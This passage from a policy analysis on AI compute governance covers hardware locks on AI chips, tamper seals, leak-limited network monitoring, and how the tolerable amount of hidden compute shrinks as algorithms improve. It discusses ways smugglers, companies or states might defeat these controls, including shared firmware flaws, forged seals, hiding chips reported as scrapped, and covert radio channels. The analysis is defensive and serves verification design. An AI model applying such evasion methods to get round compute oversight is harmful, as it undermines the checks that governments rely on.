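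O'Gara and colleagues suggest using a variety of chip designs so that one flaw compromises only a fraction of the chips. This makes a very large loss less likely but doesn't reduce the average number of smuggled chips that work. Suppose each design has a 10% chance of a fatal flaw. With a single design, there is a 90% chance that no smuggled chips work and a 10% chance that all 280,000 do. With 28 independent designs of 10,000 chips each, it is almost impossible for more than 100,000 to work, but about three designs will typically be flawed. The chance of meeting the target of at most 10,000 working chips therefore falls from 90% to 22%. Variety helps a government that could tolerate 50,000 working chips but not 280,000, and hurts one with a strict limit.

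Replacing faulty firmware quickly helps in either case. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a chip stop working unless its owner updates it regularly, such as every three months. A smuggler who found a flaw in the firmware would then have to find another after the next update, unless the first flaw also let them turn off the update requirement. To protect against a stolen key, Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence.

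### The smuggler's margin

A lock can also stop smuggling by making it unprofitable. At the price of the Supermicro servers, an average smuggled chip costs about $30,000. If it resells for 1.5 to 2 times that, the markup is $15,000 to $30,000. That markup also has to cover shipping, bribes and the risk of prison. A smuggler who had to spend $40,000 to unlock each chip would lose money unless the buyer paid more.

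Some buyers would. If a buyer already paying double also covered the $40,000, the chip would cost $100,000, more than three times the normal price. By CNAS's rule that performance per dollar doubles every two years, the buyer would be about three and a half years behind instead of two. The lock would therefore succeed for a government that only wants to raise China's costs, even if every smuggled chip worked.

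A shared flaw removes this protection. If an attack cost $100 million to develop and nothing to repeat, using it on 280,000 chips would add about $360 to the cost of each. The markup on that many chips is worth $4–8 billion a year. Petrie recommends paying researchers to report flaws privately and suggests that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could run the scheme. DARPA has already run a $20 million AI cybersecurity contest. Smugglers could afford to offer many times that amount for a single flaw, though most researchers would presumably refuse to sell to them.

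A state that wants chips for its own use would weigh the cost of unlocking them against what it can do with the compute and what it would otherwise pay for it, rather than against a resale margin. Chinese companies have paid about $80,000 per H100e for H20s. At that rate, a smuggled chip would be worth buying even if it cost $100,000 to unlock.

The number of chips a state can unlock may therefore depend more on time and specialists than on money. An allowance of 10,000 chips a year is about 27 a day. If a specialised laboratory needed a day for each chip, the state would exceed the allowance with 28 laboratories, which is well within a large country's means. If each chip took a month, the state would need more than 800 laboratories.

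Nobody outside government knows which figure is closer. Ansari thinks physically attacking thousands of chips one by one is economically implausible even for very capable states. Petrie and Aarne are less confident. They think states can probably breach today's best enclosures, and say the cost of breaching each additional device is hard to estimate. O'Gara and colleagues mention reports from 2023 of assembly lines converting gaming cards for AI data centres, which is some evidence that hardware modification can become routine. But those cards had no enclosure designed to prevent it.

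### Seals for auditors

A company subject to domestic licensing usually can't risk being caught, so the lock on its chips doesn't have to survive an open attack. The regulator mainly needs auditors to be able to see when someone has tampered with a chip, and even a poor seal may be enough for that.

A company with 100,000 H100s could carry out a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days by falsifying the meters on 32,000 of them. If its technicians restored the seals so well that an auditor who examined a falsified meter noticed only one time in ten, each random inspection would have a 3.2% chance of exposing the company. Auditors would then need 71 inspections for a 90% chance of catching it. If the company took longer and worked more efficiently, so that it needed only 3,200 chips, auditors would need about 720 inspections, which would cost less than $150,000 at CNAS's figure of $200 each.

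Petrie and Aarne warn that a company could hide altered chips from auditors by reporting them as lost, so auditors should ask to see the remains of any chip the company has scrapped.

Seals reveal physical tampering, but a company is more likely to attack the software. Ansari expects companies to look for weak points in firmware and in the rules that classify workloads, since they can exploit both without opening a chip. Petrie and Aarne add that a company caught exploiting a firmware flaw could plausibly deny having done it on purpose. Auditors therefore also need signed reports of which firmware each chip is running, and manufacturers must fix flaws quickly.

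The need for accomplices doesn't always prevent such a fraud. Petrie and Aarne give the example of Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped rig cars to pass emissions tests.

### Locks that outlast a treaty

A state that cheats while staying in a treaty has the same reason as a company to avoid visible tampering, so seals and random inspections can work against it too, although it can afford better forgers. Once a state quits the treaty or expels the inspectors, it no longer has that reason, and the locks on its declared chips must hold until the other parties can respond.

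Petrie and colleagues designed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, partly for this situation. A flexHEG consists mainly of a tamper-responsive enclosure and, inside it, a "guarantee processor" that sits between the AI chip and the outside world. The processor can read everything that enters or leaves the chip, so it can produce signed statements such as "this model took less than 10^26 FLOP to train" without revealing the model. It can also enforce rules, and the parties can require several governments to approve any change to those rules. If someone breaks the enclosure, the flexHEG erases its signing key and can permanently disable the chip.

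The earlier formula for tolerable hidden compute also shows how long the locks must hold. Suppose a state has 40 million declared H100e, algorithms that make each chip ten times as useful, and a model three months of full-speed work away from superintelligence. If it quits the agreement, the other parties notice immediately but need a year to respond. By the sixfold rule, they can tolerate about 1.7 million unlocked H100e, so the locks must keep about 96% of the state's chips unusable for that year.

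If the state had to attack its chips one at a time, it would need to unlock about 4,600 H100e a day to exceed that amount within the year. That would be a huge industrial operation, unless each chip were by then worth ten H100e, in which case 460 chips a day would be enough. So a lock that is only moderately hard to open could be adequate if each chip needs its own attack. If the chips shared a flaw, the state could unlock all 40 million on the first day. It could also spend years before leaving the treaty practising on chips it had reported as broken, so the treaty's designers can't assume it would need any of the response year for research.

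Licences that need another party's signature would add a second obstacle, but they must be short because each chip keeps running until its current licence expires, even after the other parties stop signing. Six days of use on 40 million H100e, at 40% utilisation with 16-bit arithmetic, comes to about 8 × 10^27 FLOP, or 16 times the Grok 4 run. One-day licences would cut this to 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. The state might also stockpile licences before quitting. To prevent this, Petrie proposes issuing new licences only after a chip has proved that it used the old ones.

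Locks don't have to hold forever to make an agreement stable. Petrie and colleagues describe a simple model in which detection is fast enough to limit a defector's chance of winning the race to 75%. They conclude that states will keep to the agreement if they believe uncontrolled development carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe and consider winning no more than about 1.5 times as good as the existing balance of power. The same figure follows if defeat and catastrophe are valued at zero, since 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 is about 1. If locks cut the chance of winning to 50%, winning would have to be worth 2.2 times the existing balance of power for a state to gain by defecting.

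States may refuse such locks because another government could use them to shut down their data centres. Ansari considers this a greater obstacle than the engineering. Petrie and colleagues offer flexHEGs that can only verify, but those wouldn't delay a state that quits. A state with its own chip factories could also leave gradually by making chips without enclosures.

### Do the proposals disagree?

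In 2024, Petrie thought firmware licensing was worth having even though physical attacks could defeat it, because attackers might struggle to repeat them reliably on thousands of chips. A year later, Petrie and colleagues wanted enclosures that could resist "even highly-motivated nation states". The change probably reflects the papers' different purposes more than a new opinion about how secure chips are. The first paper was about hindering smugglers within a year, and the second about persuading rival governments to trust each other's chips. Petrie and colleagues accept that early versions may have to compromise on security.

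In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang ask for much less. They write that firmware features "are not intended to achieve perfect security" and should reduce the expected number of smuggled chips that work. Their strategy uses such features mainly to keep chips from terrorists and small rogue states. They expect the threat of sabotage to restrain the superpowers, so the features don't have to stop China.

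But the expected number of working chips is a poor measure of success if one flaw can unlock every chip. A lock with a 10% chance of complete failure reduces that number by 90%, yet if it fails, a terrorist group might have as many working chips as it would have without the lock. Such a group couldn't run 28 chip laboratories, but it might buy a flaw that someone else had found.

Ansari argues that the standard should be tamper-evident assurance, like the IAEA's. Attacks should cost companies and well-funded private groups more than compliance, and attacks by states should leave traces. This is compatible with Petrie's view of smuggling, and Petrie and Aarne agree that tamper evidence is enough for verification.

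The main disagreement is about a treaty member that openly unlocks its chips. Under Ansari's standard, the other members would know, but the chips would still work. Knowing is enough if they can respond before the state gets what it wants, which might take only months with 40 million H100e and an advanced model. Ansari also rates hardware off-switches a strong fit for a treaty, but they are of little use against a state that can openly remove them. A treaty that relies on off-switches therefore needs the enclosures that Petrie and colleagues propose, while seals are enough for one that relies on inspections and a quick response.

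### Small leaks from monitored sites

Inspectors can rely less on the chips' own security if they monitor the network cables. Network taps copy the data passing between AI chips and their users, or between groups of chips, so that inspectors can check whether it matches the declared work. But the owner might bypass the taps, for instance by sending data by radio, sound or power lines. Equipment that blocked all such channels completely would be extremely expensive.

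MIRI proposes tolerating a channel of a few kilobits per second. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, contains 5.6 × 10^11 bits. At 5 kilobits per second, copying it out would take about three and a half years, longer than the three years allowed in the earlier treaty example for finding and stopping a covert project. A channel this slow would also be useless for the usual methods of training a model across several groups of chips.

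Information theory shows why a small tolerance saves so much effort. The maximum rate of a channel is

$$C = B \log_2\left(1+\frac{S}{N}\right)$$

where $B$ is its bandwidth in hertz and $S/N$ is the ratio of signal power to noise power. To hold a one-gigahertz channel to one kilobit per second, the inspectors must keep the signal below about a millionth of the noise. They can do so with metal enclosures that weaken the signal and jammers that add noise. To reduce the rate to zero, they would have to eliminate the signal entirely.

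MIRI estimates that the equipment would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight racks worth about $32 million, or at most 0.5% of the racks' value. Guards and inspections would cost extra, and taking apart ten racks to look for hidden transmitters could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware. The estimate comes from three weeks of research, and MIRI recommends building and attacking a prototype before anyone relies on the design. The design assumes an owner who wants to avoid detection, so it offers no protection once a state expels the inspectors.

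The limit has to apply to the whole site. If 100 groups of racks each leaked 5 kilobits per second and each sent a different part of the model, the entire 70-billion-parameter model would leave the site in 13 days. A limit that protects a model may not protect the ideas behind it. At 5 kilobits per second, a 30,000-character description of a better algorithm would take less than a minute to send.

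## Why the tolerable amount changes over time

Even if nothing leaks from a monitored site, hidden chips become more useful over time because developers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with less computation. So a tolerance of 100,000 H100e may be too high a year after a government sets it. If the aim is to stay ahead of a rival, the tolerance may instead be lower than necessary, because the leader's own stock of chips has grown.

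### Cheaper capability

Researchers measure software progress by how fast the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls. The best-known estimate, from data for 2012 to 2023, is that it falls threefold a year. Estimates from newer models are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with record-low compute. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold on a weighted average. The post's forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

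Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) reviews the available estimates and gives an estimate of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a more cautious range of two- to sixfold, taken from a 2024 study.

The estimates vary so much partly because companies rarely disclose training compute, so each estimate is based on only a handful of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that carelessly extrapolating from such a pair gives a fivefold improvement every month, which compounds to 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, per year.

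Suppose that a treaty tolerates 100,000 hidden H100e in December 2026 because a larger stock could reach a dangerous capability before anyone stopped it. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the tolerance halves about every seven and a half months, to 50,000 by July 2027 and 25,000 by March 2028. Other rates give very different schedules:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | Tolerance after 1 year (H100e) | After 2 years | After 3 years |
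|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 13 months | 53,000 | 28,000 | 15,000 |
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 33,000 | 11,000 | 3,700 |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 20-fold | 2.8 months | 5,000 | 250 | 12 |

The faster rates describe how quickly developers catch up with existing models, and some of the reduction in compute may come from training on those models' outputs. The first developer to reach a new capability can't train on the outputs of a model that already has it, so a treaty meant to prevent a new capability should probably assume a slower rate than a licensing rule meant to control an existing one.

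The top row of the table comes from research on why software progress has been so fast. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress from 2017 to 2023 to two changes. Developers replaced the LSTM, an older type of neural network, with the Transformer, and they later found a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes save more compute in larger training runs, so some of the progress that seemed to come from new ideas came from larger runs.

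Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests that a cap on the size of training runs would last longer than Scher and colleagues feared when they assumed that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. On the paper's figures, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 for developers whose runs grew with the frontier, but only 155-fold for runs held at 10^18 FLOP, and nearly all of that smaller gain came from the Transformer. With runs held at that size, the compute needed halves about every 13 months instead of every 7.

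This is encouraging for a treaty, but the evidence is thin. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolated from them to 10^23 FLOP. The experiments also left out post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions, where much recent progress has happened.

Better chips don't change a tolerance stated in H100e, since the unit already accounts for speed, but they make a given stock smaller, cheaper and easier to hide. Epoch AI finds that leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, a stock of 100,000 H100e that draws 130 megawatts today would draw about 24 megawatts if built with 2031 chips. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. If that continues, the same stock would also cost about a seventh as much.

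Licensing rules and treaties are weakened most when a given capability becomes cheaper to reach. An export control that aims to preserve a lead in compute is weakened much less, because a published algorithm helps both sides. A control meant only to raise costs loses a little of its effect. Performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, so a buyer who pays double is 1.7 years behind, instead of the two years that CNAS's older figure implied.

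### A growing stock

The world's stock of chips also grows, so a fixed tolerance becomes a smaller share of it. At 200 million H100e, tolerating 100,000 undetected H100e requires 99.95% coverage. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. The stock is now about 55 million H100e, and if sales keep growing at that rate, it will pass 200 million in 2028.

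| End of year | World stock (H100e) | Share that can go uncovered, tolerance fixed at 100,000 | Same, if the tolerance falls threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 55 million | 1 in 550 | 1 in 550 |
| 2027 | 140 million | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 4,200 |
| 2028 | 360 million | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 32,000 |

The main difficulty is keeping the registry accurate as it grows. On this trend, manufacturers would sell about 220 million H100e in 2028. If the registry lost track of one in every 2,000 new chips, 110,000 H100e would go untracked that year. This matters most for a treaty, because a state can pool the untracked chips.

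Even figures in H100e may understate the growth in what chips can do. Epoch AI finds that capacity for running AI agents is growing faster than the total in H100e, so the average H100e can now do about 1.8 times as much of that work as a year earlier. If a government mainly fears large numbers of hidden AI agents, it should lower its tolerance in H100e to compensate.

### A growing frontier

Where the aim is relative advantage, growth can raise the tolerable amount. With a world stock of 20 million H100e, a government that wanted a lead of 10 to 1 over China could tolerate about 500,000 smuggled H100e. If the world stock and China's own supply both grow to 2.75 times their earlier size, the tolerable amount grows by the same factor, to about 1.4 million. But if China's own supply grew to 5 million H100e instead of 3.6 million, the tolerable amount would be zero.

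The aim of keeping a rival from training frontier models also becomes easier to meet. If 20,000 H100e are just enough to complete a frontier run in a year today, and frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year, a rival will need about 100,000 next year to complete a frontier run in the same time. But the original 20,000 will then be able to train a model better than today's best. The exporting government has to decide whether it cares about how its rival compares with the leaders or about what the rival can do.

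Treaty negotiators face the same choice. A large legal AI sector may offset a rival's small covert project, but a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon is dangerous even if the best laboratories have models a thousand times larger.

### The enforcement breaking point

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how enforcement changes as the dangerous amount of compute shrinks. They define a measure's enforcement breaking point as the compute threshold at which the measure stops being effective. For example, satellites might be enough to enforce a ban on runs above 10^27 FLOP, but they would not be enough for a ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP, because a run that broke the lower limit could fit in a much smaller building.

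They divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping known chips from breaking the rules, keeping new chips from escaping, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Inspectors watch known chips one by one, so a lower threshold doesn't make each chip harder to watch. As a last resort, they can cut the power. New chips come from a handful of factories. A low enough threshold might eventually make secret factories feasible, but these would be larger and easier to find than the data centres they supplied. A hidden data centre looks more like an ordinary building as it gets smaller.

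The rates above give a rough estimate of when this failure would occur. Suppose that satellites can reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, about 10,000 H100e today, and that the tolerable amount starts at 100,000 H100e. If new chips can still reach hidden sites, the compute that fits below 10 megawatts grows by 40% a year. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, then after about 19 months the tolerable amount would be less than a site can hold without satellites reliably finding it. If the compute needed falls tenfold each year, this would take less than 11 months.

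Keeping new chips out of hidden sites would extend these times only to about 25 and 12 months. Koopmanschap and Barten say that inspectors would then need to search only when the agreement begins. But the chips they miss become more dangerous as algorithms improve. Even if a fifth of those chips fail each year, a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency makes the remaining chips 2.4 times as useful as the whole stock was a year before. The first search therefore has to miss no more chips than will be tolerable several years later.

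Koopmanschap and Barten's ranking depends on governments having already built strong controls over known and new chips. No such controls exist yet. Smugglers have probably diverted hundreds of thousands of H100e, so control of new chips is currently failing even at quite a high threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten also caution against putting all research into detection, where progress may be harder than on the other two tasks.

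### Capability without chips

The strongest objection to any compute tolerance is that a rival needs few chips if it can use what others have produced with theirs. It could steal a model's weights, train its own model on another's outputs (distillation), use published algorithms, or improve a finished model by running it longer on each problem. An inspectorate could account for every chip without detecting any of these methods.

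Theft is often unnecessary, since many developers publish their weights. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were on average four months behind the best closed ones. In July 2026, Axios reported in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* that open-weight Chinese models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. OpenRouter undercounts the use of closed models, because most of their users go straight to the developer. Luong argues in *Two Loops* (2026) that China's open approach has let its laboratories work close to the frontier despite having much less compute.

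Distillation takes little data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that about 4 billion tokens (word fragments) are enough to distil the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Smaller distilled models perform worse. DeepSeek-R1 scores 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scores 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scores 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, but not tenfold.

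Published ideas spread nearly as fast. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one.

Using more compute at inference weakens limits on training runs, because a model trained below 10^26 FLOP can perform like a larger one if it uses enough compute to answer each question. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Inference compute is less of a problem for a tolerance stated in chips or chip-days, because inference uses chips too.

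Defenders of compute limits reply that anyone who has a model still needs chips to run and improve it. A thief with 10,000 H100e could run about 0.6% as many copies of a stolen model as OpenAI could have run with the 1.7 million H100e it used at the end of 2025. Most compute at AI companies goes to research experiments, even at MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which can copy a good deal from the leaders.

The same amount of hidden compute can run more copies of an equally capable AI each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year. Some of that decline comes from cheaper hardware and competition, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes the same researchers as attributing about threefold a year to algorithms. If algorithms kept improving at that rate for three years, 1,000 hidden H100e could then run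 as many equally capable copies as 27,000 could at the start. But more copies may not speed up research in proportion. Epoch AI argued in July 2026 that even millions of automated researchers could be held back because work is hard to divide and recombine. If so, a project with few copies is at less of a disadvantage than its chip count suggests.

China's record since 2023 is the best available test of the claim that compute limits the speed of research. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. By the sixfold rule for research speed used earlier, having about a seventh as much compute should make China's progress four to five times slower, leaving it more than two years behind after three years. But Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, and never by more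 than 14.

The rule describes automated research by an isolated project, so it wasn't meant to predict this race. The 10% also excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. But the discrepancy is large enough to suggest that copying makes up for much of a shortage of chips. Still, every model at the frontier over the same period was American, so chips may matter much more for getting ahead than for staying a few months behind.

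The objection is very serious for a government that wants to keep a capability from a rival altogether, since limits on chips won't achieve this if the rival can download the model. It is less serious for a treaty meant to stop a covert project from overtaking everyone else, because a project that is ahead has nobody to copy. In both cases, the tolerance can be lowered to account for the compute that copying is likely to save. If distillation cuts the compute needed fivefold, a tolerance of 100,000 H100e falls to 20,000 for anyone with access to a leading model's outputs.

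### Keeping the target current

The simplest way to keep a target up to date is to revise it on a schedule. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends that every threshold come with a mechanism for updating it. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would allow changes after it took effect and keep small the number of governments needed to approve them. The tolerable amount can fall between revisions, so the target has to start below it. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a target revised annually has to start at a third of the tolerable amount to still be safe after 12 months. A target revised quarterly could start at about three-quarters.

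Frequent revision gives the parties more chances to block a change or demand something in return for it. They could avoid this by agreeing in advance on an automatic reduction, but they might choose the wrong rate. If they lowered the target tenfold a year when the tolerable amount was falling only 1.9-fold a year, the target would be nearly 150 times too strict after three years.

A target stated as a fraction of the frontier does not have to be renegotiated as the frontier grows, and it suits a policy that aims to preserve a lead. The parties must still agree on whether the frontier means a leading company's compute or the world's stock. At the end of 2025, 1% of OpenAI's compute was 17,000 H100e, while 1% of the world's stock was about 200,000 H100e. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are increasing their compute faster than the world as a whole, so a target tied to either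 company's compute would grow faster than one tied to the world's stock.

A target set as a share of the largest data centre does not limit absolute danger, because the tolerated amount rises whenever someone builds a larger legal site. The largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has about 1.5 million H100e, and Epoch AI finds that the record doubles every seven months. At that rate, a limit of 1% of the largest site would rise from 15,000 H100e to about 49,000 in a year. If algorithms also became three times as efficient in that year, a hidden site at the limit would be about ten times as powerful as before.

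For a rule about a dangerous capability, it would make more sense to measure that capability directly. A testing body could define the capability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and track the least compute anyone had used to reach it. The tolerance would fall whenever a developer reached the capability with less compute than before. Treaty inspectors would know how much compute each declared run had used, so they would have better data than outside researchers do now.

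Measurement is expensive and imprecise, though, and developers can train models to do well on particular tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives estimates ranging from 0.1 to 1.6 units on its scale for how much capability improves each year at a fixed training budget. A test can also show that 10,000 chips are enough to build a capability only after somebody has built it. A treaty against superintelligence would therefore have to extrapolate from weaker systems and leave a large margin.

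Governments could also try to slow the fall itself by restricting research or the publication of algorithms and weights. Scher and colleagues would ban some research outright, which they admit is "controversial and normally a bad idea". A ban would mean monitoring scientists as well as chips, and secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to check whether the legal projects are safe. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how long such bans would delay the fall.

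Forethought's analysis suggests that a research ban is less necessary if governments cap the size of training runs, because many of the most valuable algorithms may then never show their full benefit. The ban is harder to maintain if governments let compute grow while trying to hold algorithms back, as Plan A does. Even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale, so researchers with enough chips would probably stumble on the improvement. The AI Futures Project lists two ideas for further work that might help: limiting compute instead of algorithms, which it thinks would be easier to enforce, and steering research towards algorithms that work only at large scale, which would be of little use to a covert project.
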